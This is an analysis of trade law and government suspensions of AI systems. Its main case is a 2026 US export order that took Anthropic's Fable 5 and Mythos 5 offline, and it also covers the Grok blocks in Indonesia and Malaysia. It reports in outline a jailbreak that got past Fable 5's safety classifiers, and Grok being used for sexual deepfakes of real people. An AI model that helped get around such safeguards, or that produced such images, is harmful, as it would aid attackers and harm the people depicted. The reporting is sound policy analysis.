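# Emergency clauses in trade law and the suspension of AI systems

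## What trade law has to do with stopping an AI system

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department barred Anthropic, an American AI developer, from giving any foreign national access to its newest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. The company announced in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that it was switching both off for every customer.

The order was an export control, a restriction on what a country's companies may supply to foreigners. It can therefore fall under international trade law, the treaties in which states promise one another to keep their markets open. The most important of these are the treaties of the World Trade Organization (WTO), which has 166 members, and many states have also signed regional and bilateral agreements. The treaties contain clauses that let a state restrict trade when, for example, a surge of imports ruins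 an industry, a war breaks out, or a shipment of food turns out to be unsafe. Negotiators settled the wording of most of these clauses between the 1940s and the 1990s with steel and beef in mind, not software that people all over the world use through the internet and that a government may want to stop within hours.

A suspension is a temporary government order that stops the supply of an AI system or model to some or all users. Governments can impose one from several positions, and trade law applies differently in each.

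### Import blocks, export cut-offs and general stops

In an import block, a state stops people on its territory from using a foreign AI system that remains available elsewhere. Italy came close to this in March 2023, when its data-protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italian users' data and OpenAI took ChatGPT offline in the country for about four weeks. This kind of dispute is familiar to trade lawyers, because a foreign supplier has lost a market and its government can complain.

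In an export cut-off, the state where the developer is based forbids it to serve users abroad. Trade agreements give the injured side less protection in this case. The rules on goods cover export bans as well as import bans, but most commitments on services protect foreign suppliers who want to enter a market, and few protect customers who lose a foreign supplier.

In a general stop, a state ends supply of an AI system to everyone, including its own residents. If the developer is domestic, no foreign competitor loses a sale, though customers in other countries lose the service. If the developer is foreign, its government may still object that the order harms its company most, even though the order doesn't mention nationality.

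The June order shows how an export cut-off can become a general shutdown in practice. CADE Project's *Anthropic disables Fable 5 and Mythos 5 after US order* (2026) points out that the US government did not demand a general shutdown. The order was formally an export cut-off, but it also covered foreign nationals inside the United States, including Anthropic's own non-citizen employees. Fortune (2026) reported the company's argument that an order of that scope left it no choice but to disable the models for everyone. A provider that has only an email address and a payment card for each user presumably cannot quickly determine their nationality.

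### Legal power and trade permission

A government's power to stop an AI system comes from domestic law or, in the European Union, from EU law, such as an export-control statute, a product-safety act or a data-protection regulation. Trade agreements do not grant it. Italy's authority acted under the EU's data-protection regulation. The US government has not published the June order, but according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026), Anthropic described it as citing "national security authorities", meaning powers under US law. Trade law determines only whether using such a power breached a commitment to other states.

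A treaty exception excuses a measure that would otherwise breach trade rules, but it does not give a government the power to take that measure. A government with no statute that reaches a model's developer or host therefore cannot rely on an exception instead, however well it fits. A government that has the power under its own law can act even if no exception applies, and its order fully binds the company. Anthropic could not have refused on the ground that the order breached WTO rules. Only governments can bring WTO cases, and the 1994 US statute that implemented the WTO agreements gives private parties no claim or defence under them. The EU's Court of Justice has also declined, except in narrow circumstances, to strike down EU measures for breach of WTO law.

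When a state orders a company to stop an AI system, the company's lawyers ask that day whether the state has the power to do so, and months later trade diplomats take up whether trade law permits it. Trade law still matters because a state that breaks a trade promise may lose market access elsewhere. The prospect of that loss can weaken or delay an order while officials are still drafting it, and it can discourage other states from joining in.

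### Three agreements

The General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT) covers goods, which for AI means chips, servers, robots and cars with AI built in. Members promise to keep tariffs under agreed ceilings, to treat all members' goods alike, to treat imported goods no worse than domestic ones once inside the country, and not to ban or ration imports or exports.

The General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS) covers services, including those that a supplier in one country delivers to a user in another, such as a chatbot hosted abroad. This form of trade is called cross-border supply. The GATS binds members more loosely than the GATT does. Each member has a schedule of the service sectors it agrees to open, and each entry is called a commitment. In sectors it has not listed, a member may shut out foreign suppliers, provided it treats them all alike. Whether a state may block a foreign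 AI service can therefore depend on how its schedule described computer services in the 1990s.

The Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade (TBT Agreement) applies to product rules. *World Trade Organization 14th Ministerial Conference Outcomes*, from the International Institute for Sustainable Development, gives general product-safety requirements as the typical case. WTO members may write such rules for safety or national security but may not restrict trade more than those aims require. They must also notify one another of drafts in advance, unless the matter is urgent. The agreement covers only goods, so it would apply to a safety rule for household robots but not to one for a chatbot.

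WTO members have never settled whether downloaded files, such as an AI model, count as goods or services. In 1998 they pledged not to charge customs duties on "electronic transmissions", but IISD notes that the meaning of that phrase has never been clear.

### How a WTO dispute runs

A WTO dispute begins when one government asks another for consultations. If these fail after 60 days, or 20 in urgent cases, the complaining government can request a panel, normally of three adjudicators. The other government can refuse the request once. On 24 November 2026, Washington refused Brazil's first request for a panel on extra US duties of 25 and 12.5 per cent, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). If Brazil asks again, the panel goes ahead unless every member, including Brazil, agrees to drop it.

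A panel first decides which obligation applies and whether the defending state breached it. The complaining state must prove both points. If there is a breach, the defending state must prove that an exception covers what it did. But for product rules under the TBT Agreement, the safety aim is part of the obligation itself, so the complaining state must show that a less restrictive rule would have achieved that aim.

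China's case against the US Inflation Reduction Act followed this sequence. The 2022 act offered bonus tax credits to renewable-energy projects that used American steel, iron and components. Naidu (2026) recounts the case in *Into the Void*, an analysis for the South Centre, a research organisation of developing countries. The United States did not contest the breaches. Its only defence was the GATT exception for measures that protect public morals, and it argued that the credits responded to unfair Chinese trade practices. The panel read the statute, the legislative history and the remarks of cabinet members and senators, and found references to energy security and domestic manufacturing but no moral concerns. The design of the credits also weakened the defence, since a project built with foreign steel lost only the bonus and still received the basic credit. The panel rejected the defence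 on 30 January 2026.

A government that suspends an AI system and later wants to rely on one of the general exceptions should expect the same scrutiny, so it has good reason to describe the danger in the order when it signs it. Naidu notes that in an earlier case against Colombia, a panel gave little weight to official statements made after the dispute began. According to Anthropic, the letter it received gave no specific details of the security concern.

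A state that loses a WTO case must bring its measure into line with the rules from then on, but it pays nothing for the harm already done. If it does not comply, the winner may withdraw trade benefits of equal value. WTO panels cannot order anything like an injunction, so the measure stays in force while the case runs. China had also challenged a tax credit for clean vehicles, but it withdrew that claim after Congress ended the credit, because a finding would have served no purpose.

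Because trade disputes move slowly, short emergency measures are close to immune. China filed its complaint in March 2024, and the panel reported 22 months later. The June order lasted 18 days, from 12 June until the Commerce Department ended it on 30 June (Digital Policy Alert, 2026). Even on the urgent timetable, a government that objected on the first day could not have asked for a panel before the order ended. A suspension lasting years would not have this protection, and most of the legal argument about trade permission concerns that case.

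### Four ways out of a promise

A state that wants to depart from a trade obligation without breaking the rules has four kinds of clause to choose from.

| Clause | What has to be true | How long it lasts | What the state owes the others |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Safeguard | A surge of imports seriously injures domestic producers, or threatens to | Four years, or eight with an extension | Compensation; failing that, harmed states may withdraw benefits of equal value (rebalancing) |
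| Exception | The measure serves a listed aim such as health, public order or security | As long as the reason holds | Nothing, if the defence succeeds |
| Provisional measure | A risk seems real but the scientific evidence is incomplete | Until a review, within a reasonable time | A duty to look for better evidence |
| Waiver | Three quarters of members accept that circumstances are exceptional | Until a date the members fix | A yearly review, if it lasts more than a year |

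The WTO's clause on provisional measures is in its agreement on food safety and animal and plant health, and nobody has written a counterpart for software. Such a clause seems a natural fit for AI, because a regulator facing a newly discovered dangerous capability would have to act before the evidence was available. Safeguards protect producers from competition, but a model can be dangerous without taking customers from any domestic firm. The GATS has no working safeguard, because members never finished negotiating one. A waiver needs the other members' consent in advance, so a state that has to act alone and quickly cannot use one.

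The remaining options are the exceptions, which a state can invoke immediately and on its own, and defend later if anyone complains. The security exceptions are the most attractive because the United States maintains that they are self-judging, meaning that the invoking state alone decides whether the conditions hold. It is pressing other members to accept this view.

### Enforcement in late 2026

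The WTO's dispute system has had no functioning court of appeal for seven years. Its Appellate Body has seven seats and needs three members to hear a case, but the terms of two of the last three members ran out in December 2019 (Kluwer Arbitration Blog, 2020). The United States had been blocking replacements, and it still does. On 24 November 2026 Colombia, on behalf of 132 WTO members, proposed for the 102nd time to start filling the seats. The United States refused again, arguing that the Appellate Body had invented rights and obligations that WTO members never agreed to. It says it has identified 56 examples from 2000 to 2019.

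A panel report binds the parties only once WTO members adopt it, and an appeal puts adoption on hold until the Appellate Body has ruled. The Appellate Body has no members, so a state that loses before a panel can appeal and the report never takes effect. Trade lawyers call this an appeal into the void. The United States appealed the Inflation Reduction Act report in this way on 23 February 2026. The next day, it blocked appointments to the Appellate Body for the 95th time (Kanth 2026, *In a twist, US appeals to Appellate Body that it keeps non-functional*).

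Naidu counts more than thirty such appeals, over half of them filed by developing countries, so the practice is no longer only American. Naidu's conclusion that the United States faces no material pressure to comply is right about the formal system but somewhat too strong in general. Since 2021 EU law has allowed the Commission to retaliate when an opponent appeals into the void, and a large economy can also retaliate outside the rules. Small states can do neither to much effect, so Naidu's argument is strongest for them.

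In 2020 some WTO members set up a substitute for the Appellate Body, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement (MPIA). Participants agree to send appeals among themselves to arbitrators drawn at random from a pool of ten. Cambodia joined in September 2026, bringing the arrangement to 62 members with 60.4 per cent of world trade, according to The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). The EU, the United Kingdom, China, Japan, Canada, Australia and Brazil all take part, but the United States does not. If the EU blocked a Chinese AI model and China complained, the case could therefore end in a binding award. If the EU blocked an American model, or the United States cut off European users again, the side that lost before a panel could stall the case by appealing to the Appellate Body, which has no members to hear it.

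Reform of the WTO looked briefly possible in March 2026, when trade ministers met in Yaoundé, Cameroon, for its 14th Ministerial Conference. Junio (2026) reports in *MC14 in Yaoundé* that they left without a declaration or a work plan for reform, and that the 1998 pledge on electronic transmissions lapsed on the last day. IISD reports slightly more progress, saying that ministers had agreed on a direction for reform, but that its formal adoption depended on a deal about digital duties, which failed. They sent the package back to the General Council in Geneva, which runs the WTO between conferences.

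A two-day WTO General Council meeting in October ended without decisions on reform or the lapsed pledge (Law360, *WTO General Council Meeting Concludes Without Decisions*). The WTO (2026) reported that members still disagreed on whether to reopen existing rules at all. Trade β Blog's *Talks rich in ideas, but poor (so far) in prospects of agreement* (2026) also saw little prospect of agreement so far.

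In separate talks on dispute settlement on 27 October, WTO members discussed making panel reports final. This would bear directly on AI suspensions, and it would end appeals into the void without reviving the Appellate Body. Members have not agreed on anything yet. The next general session on WTO reform is due on 9 December.

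## The US order that took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 are one model with two sets of protections. The model is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so when Anthropic released it on 9 June 2026, it gave Mythos 5, the version with fewer protections, only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, its programme for defensive cybersecurity. The public got Fable 5, in which classifiers (smaller AI systems that screen requests and answers) block work that could help an attacker. Anthropic says that it, the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute and private testers spent thousands of hours attacking these protections before the launch, and that nobody found a universal way around them.

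Researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies some of its computing power, then found a jailbreak, a way around the model's protections, that let Fable 5 do some security work its classifiers should have blocked. The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the finding to the White House. Bracy, in *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*, relays Politico's account of the tense calls that followed, in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued with the national cyber director, the Treasury secretary and the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, but failed to persuade them. Christakis (2026), in *The Anthropic episode*, writes that officials first asked the company to withdraw the models voluntarily, including for American users, and reportedly gave it ninety minutes.

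Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 pm Eastern time on Friday 12 June. Bloomberg obtained a copy, and its report appears in News Times as *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Lutnick wrote that "until further notice" Anthropic needed a licence to supply either model to any destination abroad or to any "foreign person" anywhere. He threatened criminal and civil penalties and did not explain why the restriction was necessary. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so within hours it disabled both models for everyone. Its older models stayed available.

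Anthropic's technical staff met Commerce officials on Monday 15 June, and talks continued daily. On Friday 26 June, Lutnick sent a second letter lifting the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign staff. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) puts the list at more than 100 US institutions. Fable 5 stayed offline, so the version with fewer protections came back first, presumably because the government could choose who used it.

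On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether, and on 1 July Fable 5 returned worldwide with a new classifier. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the classifier blocks the technique in Amazon's report more than 99 per cent of the time, though it also stops more harmless coding requests than before.

### How serious the flaw was

The government never published its assessment, so its case is known only through officials' statements. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, claimed that the jailbreak made a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had put its consumer product ahead of safety. A senior White House official told Politico that the administration had turned to export controls only as "a last resort", after hours of pleading with the company had failed. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the Commerce Department's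 export-control bureau, insisted to a House committee in July that the order rested on an evaluation of the risks of spreading the model and not on a phone call. When pressed on who had done the evaluation, Kessler named the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, another part of the department.

Anthropic replied that before the shutdown it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow jailbreak, and that what the jailbreak exposed was minor and already known. It later ran the same tasks on other models, and all of them, including its own much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, matched the most serious result in Amazon's report.

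Anthropic had an obvious interest in that finding, but others shared its view. Nearly 80 cybersecurity executives and experts wrote to the government that the models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good". Christakis cites a New York Times report that some of the officials involved later thought the document that caused the alarm was misleading, because OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could do the same things. On this evidence, the flaw itself probably did not justify a worldwide shutdown. But officials did not have most of this evidence on the Friday, and a small flaw in a three-day-old model could have been the first sign of a larger one.

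Anthropic also objected to the standard, arguing that no developer can prevent every jailbreak, so a rule that any jailbreak justifies a recall would stop all new frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models. Küsters makes the same point in *US Access Ban on Anthropic's Fable/Mythos 5*, written for the European think tank cep. The objection has less force against a rule based on what a jailbreak exposes. Anthropic has since proposed a similar approach with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, which would score each jailbreak on how far it takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it opens up, how easily someone could weaponize it and how easily others could find it. Amazon's discovery would presumably score low on the first of these.

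Concern about China may have been another reason for the order. Semafor reported that Washington was worried that Mythos had gone to partners too close to China, reportedly including a South Korean telecoms company. Küsters mentions an anonymous claim that a group linked to the Chinese government had gained access to Mythos 5. The government had not confirmed this claim when Küsters wrote. If the claim is true, it would help explain why the order covered a model that the public could not use.

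### The suspicion of punishment

Anthropic was already fighting the government in court when the letter came. It had refused to let the military use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance. On 27 February and 3 March 2026, President Trump and Secretary of War Pete Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk, told federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defence contractors from doing any business with it. Hegseth said the June order proved the Pentagon had been right to stop working with the company. Just Security found it unclear why Commerce had singled out Anthropic, and the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on rival models with comparable abilities.

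On 27 August, federal judge Rita Lin ruled that the Pentagon had illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism (Huamani, 2026). In her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026), Lin called the record the government submitted to justify its actions "slim".

That ruling concerns the Pentagon's designation, not the Commerce Department's letter, but it makes the suspicion about June plausible, since the same administration had misused a security power against the same company three months earlier. The government's conduct during the episode is evidence against that suspicion. Officials first asked for a voluntary withdrawal, lifted the order in under three weeks, and meanwhile asked OpenAI, a rival on much better terms with Washington, to hold back a comparable model. Most likely, officials had a real security concern and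 pursued it more roughly because they disliked the company, but nobody outside the government can rule out the harsher explanation.

### The legal machinery

The Commerce Department acted under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which lets it control exports of civilian technology that also has military uses. Its Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) does this through the Export Administration Regulations. The Biden administration had added the weights of advanced models to BIS's list of controlled items, but the Trump administration dropped that rule in May 2025. Weights are the billions of numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them and enough computing power can run a copy.

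BIS can still restrict exports of an item that is not on the list by sending an is-informed letter, a non-public notice to one company that it now needs a licence for a given export. The requirement takes effect at once, without a published draft or comment period. BIS has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chip-making equipment to particular buyers in China. According to Just Security, a broader public rule often follows.

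Lutnick's letter relied on two provisions. Under 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, BIS may require a licence where it sees an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), the department may place interim controls on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

The letter also used the idea of a deemed export. If someone in the United States releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign person, the regulations treat the release as an export to that person's home country, even if nothing leaves the United States. For individuals, a foreign person is roughly anyone who is neither a US citizen nor a lawful permanent resident. An export order could therefore bar a Canadian engineer in California from accessing a model that the engineer's employer had built.

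Neither provision fits the order well. Section 744.22 concerns a short list of countries, but the letter applied worldwide, and Lutnick did not identify any military-intelligence use. In *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), the law firm Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported offensive abilities gave BIS a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but calls a worldwide licence requirement on that ground unprecedented. In *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), a letter of 18 June, four members of Congress, two from each party, asked Lutnick whether the department had completed the interagency review and public notice that section 4817 requires before the department identifies an emerging technology and, if not, what entitled it to skip them.

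Christakis has the most convincing explanation of why an order about a security flaw treated people differently by nationality. Officials wanted the models taken offline for everyone, but no US statute gave them a clear and immediate power to order that. The International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the basis of most US sanctions, requires the president to declare an emergency that comes at least largely from abroad. The Defense Production Act is meant to make companies produce things, not withdraw them. Export controls were ready to use, and they regulate what foreigners receive. In the 1990s, Washington likewise restricted exports of strong encryption but left Americans free to use it at home.

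### Whether a prompt is an export

All of this assumes that Anthropic was exporting something. The model runs on the company's servers, and a user in Paris sends it a prompt and gets an answer back. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, distinguishes controls on the weights, on dangerous answers and on any use of the running model. The weights are the easiest fit because they are plainly technology. But customers never receive them, so a control on weights would affect only foreign staff at Anthropic, including researchers who might have to fix the flaw.

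The government's best argument is that a model's answers can themselves be exports of controlled technology. The regulations define technology as information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, and some equipment and software for cyberattacks is controlled. If a model writes out such information for someone abroad, the information has crossed a border just as if an engineer had emailed it. The government can add that a customer who asks a model enormous numbers of questions can train a rival on the replies, a practice called distillation, so access gradually transfers the model's abilities. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese laboratories do this. Reddie (2026), in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain*, describes the underlying difficulty that the technology stays in the United States while its capability becomes available everywhere.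 Export rules that ignored this would miss the most important transfer.

Those who argue that a chat with a model is not an export can cite BIS's own statements. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, which remain on its website, the bureau said that remote use of cloud software is not an export. In a 2016 rule, it explained that potential access to technology is not a release, because a release has to reveal the technology. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* adds a good analogy. The regulations exclude object code, the form of a program that a computer runs, from deemed exports, even though a skilled person can, with effort, reconstruct the source code from it. By the same reasoning, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat a release.

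In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote access. The bill was still pending in June. It suggests that the government did not already have this power, but does not prove it, because legislators sometimes write into law a power that an agency already claims.

The objectors have the better argument about access as such, but the government has a real argument about dangerous answers. Rozenshtein, writing before the text of the letter was public, thought the legal basis at least plausible. Lutnick, however, did not rely on that argument. He required a licence for the models themselves, without mentioning particular answers or saying which controlled items they might help someone build. To justify so wide a ban by the danger of some answers, the government would also have had to show that Anthropic's filters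 could not be trusted to stop them, which was the fact in dispute.

### Legion LegalTech v. United States

One Anthropic customer, Legion LegalTech, sued the US government over the order on 23 June in the federal court in Washington, DC. Anthropic was not a party to the suit. Legion, a San Jose company, used Anthropic's models to build drafting and case-management software for lawyers and employed Canadian developers working from Canada. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) quotes its claim that the harm was "immediate, irreparable, and existential", because a company cannot win back ground it loses to competitors during a suspension. Legion asked the judge to set the order aside and said it would seek an injunction in the meantime. Among other grounds, it argued that the order went beyond what the Export Control Reform Act allows and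 that the models' output was informational material, which US sanctions law protects from control.

The government lifted the order a week later, and Legion dropped the case. Legion's lawyers confirm the dismissal in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The suspension ended too soon for a US court to rule on whether access to a model is an export, so BIS can make the same claim again. It also ended too soon for a WTO panel to rule.

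### Allies without access

The order applied to allies as well as adversaries. The UK's AI Security Institute lost access to the models while evaluating them. The EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, had been discussing access to Mythos only days earlier. Downing Street asked the White House for a British exemption and heard that there was "zero chance", according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The EU also negotiated with the White House, since Anthropic could no longer decide whom to serve.

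In a restrained public response, European Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said that the episode further illustrated Europe's need for technological sovereignty and that measures should not discriminate against partners. Discrimination is a ground for complaint in trade law, but it is doubtful how far WTO commitments cover an export cut-off, and the United States could invoke the security exception.

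National politicians were blunter. Bruno Retailleau, a former French interior minister and a candidate for president in 2027, said that a country dependent on others for technology "can be unplugged overnight". The British MP Al Carns complained that hospitals and researchers had lost a model because a foreign government had switched it off. Christakis thinks talk of a "kill switch" aimed at Europe is wrong, since Americans lost the models too and the first request covered all users. That seems right about the intention, but the dependence remains, as Christakis concedes.

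In the longer term, the order may drive customers away. In CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma*, William Reinsch, who once ran US export controls, recalls that strict US controls on night-vision equipment, communications satellites and encryption encouraged buyers to turn to other suppliers and other countries to develop alternatives. Küsters expects the same with AI and notes that the obvious alternatives are often Chinese open-weight models. Users can download and run these models themselves, so a US export order cannot take them back.

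### OpenAI's voluntary delay

While Fable 5 was still offline, the White House's cyber and science offices asked OpenAI to release its next model, GPT-5.6, only to partners that the government had approved. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) describes this as the first time Washington had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. OpenAI agreed and opened a preview on 26 June, which *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* reports went to around 20 organisations. It said publicly that this kind of government access process should not become the long-term default. Axios' *OpenAI releases GPT-5.6 and ChatGPT Work tool* (2026) reports that the general release came on 9 July, after what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called "many changes" and a "collaborative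 back and forth" with the administration.

The request did not depend on an export licence, a letter or an interpretation of what counts as an export, and it delayed the public release by about two weeks. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) traces the government's leverage to voluntary testing agreements that OpenAI and Anthropic signed in 2024. President Trump's executive order of 2 June, signed ten days before the letter to Anthropic, also set up only a voluntary scheme, under which developers may show the government a new model up to 30 days before release. The order expressly rules out reading the scheme as a licensing requirement.

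It is unclear how voluntary the scheme has been since June. When a congressman asked how the government could make the next company come forward, Kessler replied that developers who stay outside the scheme have now seen that BIS can restrict the spread of their models. OpenAI had begun working with the administration on the release before the order to Anthropic, so the threat does not fully explain its cooperation, but from 12 June it knew that refusing might lead to a similar order.

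Kessler told the committee that more rules on frontier releases would probably come and named the June executive order as the framework for now. Mayer Brown suggests that BIS could publish a general control for models above some technical threshold, using the category it reserves for newly controlled technology. When Perez reviewed the law in October 2026, Congress had still not passed legislation for stopping AI systems, so for now the government can either ask a developer to suspend a system or send another is-informed letter.

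### Speed, secrecy and the terms of restart

BIS issued the order quickly because it left out most of the people who might have slowed it down. Officials from the State, Defense and Energy departments review applications for export licences, but Kessler testified that is-informed letters do not need their formal sign-off, and this one had no interagency review. A government would want this speed if a model were helping someone attack a power grid. But skipping the review meant that nobody outside a small group tested the evidence first, and it turned out to be weaker than officials had believed.

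The order's secrecy was a separate problem. The public learned what Lutnick had written only because Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and his second letter also came out through the press. Other developers could not know which of Anthropic's actions to avoid. The four members of Congress asked whether the capability was unique to Anthropic's models and whether the department had tested all models against the same standard. The order did not state what kind of danger triggered it or how a company could end it, though an order can do both and still keep the details of a jailbreak secret, as it should.

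The harm to bystanders came largely from the nationality test. An order telling Anthropic to block a specific dangerous function for everyone might have left the rest of Fable 5 running. The talks ended with roughly that arrangement, a narrower classifier instead of a shutdown. But Anthropic needed more than two weeks to get there, so a narrow order on 12 June would still have either left the flaw open or required a full shutdown until the fix was ready.

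Access came back in stages, first for vetted users and then for everyone once the new classifier had passed testing. According to Perez, existing rules on stopping AI almost entirely neglect this kind of sequence, in which each step is tied to evidence. But the sequence came out of bargaining. The department had published no criteria for lifting the order, and the terms went well beyond fixing the flaw. Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* that Anthropic had to agree to look for and fix security risks proactively, report malicious activity to the government, and cooperate on protocols for Mythos, Fable and future models. Lutnick said he could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic failed to keep its commitments.

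## Which trade commitments a suspension would breach

If the US Commerce Department brought back its controls on Fable 5 and kept them for years, a government whose citizens had lost access to the model could complain to the WTO. It would first have to show that the United States had breached a trade commitment, and it might fail to do so because the model runs on American servers. The United States would need an exception only if the government proved a breach.

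### Whether an AI system is a good or a service

A chatbot hosted abroad is a service, so the GATS applies. A robot that runs a model on its own chips is a good, so the GATT applies, and often the TBT Agreement too. Some products combine a good and a service, such as a car whose voice assistant runs on the maker's servers. An order to stop selling the car would come under the GATT, and an order that only switched off the assistant would come under the GATS. WTO adjudicators have accepted since the 1990s that one measure can fall under both the GATT and the GATS.

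Downloaded weights are harder to classify. A model on a disk is a good. When a user downloads the same file, the United States has tended to compare it with the disk, while the EU has treated the download as a service. The classification matters because the GATT's main obligations cover every imported product, whereas protection under the GATS depends largely on each state's schedule. If the file is a good, a state that blocks a Chinese open-weight model has restricted an import, but if it is a service, the state may only have to treat China as it treats other foreign countries.

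### How a list from 1991 treats a chatbot

Most WTO members used the provisional 1991 version of the United Nations' Central Product Classification to write their services schedules. The UN has revised the classification several times since, but the schedules still refer to the 1991 version. Its heading for computer services covers software implementation, data processing, databases, advice on installing hardware, and an "other" category. The data processing entry includes key punching, optical scanning and the rental of computer time.

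Chander argues in *Artificial Intelligence and Trade* that the GATS covers AI even though the list of service sectors used for GATS commitments is old, because the agreement applies to any measure affecting trade in services, whatever the technology. The best precedent is a 2009 ruling on China's commitment on distributing sound recordings. The Appellate Body held that the commitment covered electronic distribution, which China had denied, because the words in China's schedule were generic enough for their reach to change over time. Chander counts at least 77 countries with commitments on data processing, so reading those commitments broadly would give AI companies access to much of the world.

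Many developing countries never accepted that reading. India told other members in 1999 that they could not presume that old commitments cover new technologies, and added in 2001 that new services need new commitments. Malaysia took a similar position in a 2003 discussion of financial services. The Appellate Body's ruling gives Chander the better legal argument, but the ruling depended on the wording of one schedule, and a panel could read a narrower entry differently.

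Even if the GATS covers an AI service, the service must still be classified under a single heading. Chander imagines a country that bans unlicensed medical diagnosis and applies the ban to all diagnosis by AI. A foreign company whose app checks skin for cancer objects that the country has opened its market for data processing. Chander thinks the company would probably lose, because medical services are the more specific heading and the country never opened its market for those. In a 2012 case about card payments, a panel doubted that it is easy to tell which of two headings is more specific. It looked instead for the heading that described the whole service and not just its parts, which leads to much the same result.

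A general-purpose chatbot fits this scheme badly, because for one monthly fee it answers medical questions, writes software and draws pictures. The closest category for the whole service is probably data processing or "other" computer services. A services schedule from the Southern African Development Community (SADC) notes that the 1991 list does not explicitly mention web hosting or application provisioning, but that they may fall under "other". In 2007 fifteen WTO members, including the United States, the EU and Japan, declared that computer services include hosting, data processing and the use of software in any combination. They added that other services made possible by computer services, such as accounting or medical care, are not computer services. In a dispute over a chatbot, the complaining government would describe it as data processing, and the government that had blocked it would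 argue that the answers behind the block were a different service, such as medical advice.

### What a state owes foreign AI services

Most-favoured-nation treatment is the GATS duty with the widest reach. A state must treat services and suppliers from any WTO member no less favourably than like ones from any other country. This duty applies in every sector, whether or not the state has listed it in its schedule of commitments, unless the state recorded an exemption in time.

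Market access and national treatment obligations apply only in the sectors a state has listed in its schedule, and only to the extent the schedule specifies. "None" in a schedule means the state keeps no limitations, and "unbound" means it makes no commitment. Under market access, a state may not cap the number of suppliers or the quantity of service, even if the cap also applies to domestic companies. Under national treatment, it may not treat foreign services worse than like domestic services. The rules on domestic regulation are mostly about how a state regulates. It must administer its general rules reasonably, objectively and impartially in listed sectors, and in all sectors it must give suppliers a way to have decisions reviewed promptly.

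Two services are "like" if they compete with each other, according to a 2016 Appellate Body ruling that Chander cites. Nobody has established whether an AI service is like one that a person provides. The United States once argued that an online casino differs from a physical one because software determines the results, but the panel did not rule on the point.

### The Grok blocks in Indonesia and Malaysia

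In January 2026, Malaysia and Indonesia blocked Grok, a foreign chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, which provides a real import-side case to examine. Users had been making sexual deepfakes of real people with it. *Malaysia and Indonesia move to ban Musk's Grok AI* (Ang, 2026) describes the two countries as the first in the world to act against the chatbot.

Indonesia's communications ministry announced an investigation on 7 January and suspended access to Grok on 10 January. Digital Policy Alert's *Ministry of Communication and Digital Affairs issued order suspending Grok* (2026) gives the legal basis as Ministerial Regulation 5 of 2020, whose Article 9 bars online services from containing, facilitating or spreading prohibited material. The ministry restored access on 1 February, after X, the social network that offers Grok, promised in writing to comply with Indonesian law. Antara's *Indonesia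 allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* quotes a senior official, Alexander Sabar, stressing that the restoration was conditional.

Malaysia's Communications and Multimedia Commission sent X and xAI notices on 3 and 8 January, and the companies replied on 7 and 9 January. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Malaysian Communications and Multimedia Commission issued temporary access restriction against Grok* (2026), the notices relied on section 233 of a 1998 communications act, and the commission found that the companies were depending on users to report bad images instead of fixing the system's design. The commission blocked Grok on 11 January, and DW reported that the block would last until effective safeguards were in place. According to The Vibes' *MCMC lifts Grok access restrictions on X platform* (2026), the commission lifted the block on 23 January, two days after a meeting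 at which X confirmed that it had taken the necessary measures.

The United States, where xAI is based, would be the government entitled to complain. Most-favoured-nation treatment would help it little, because Grok's closest rivals, such as ChatGPT and Gemini, are also American and stayed online. To show discrimination between countries, it would have to find a similar chatbot from another country that produced the same images and was not blocked.

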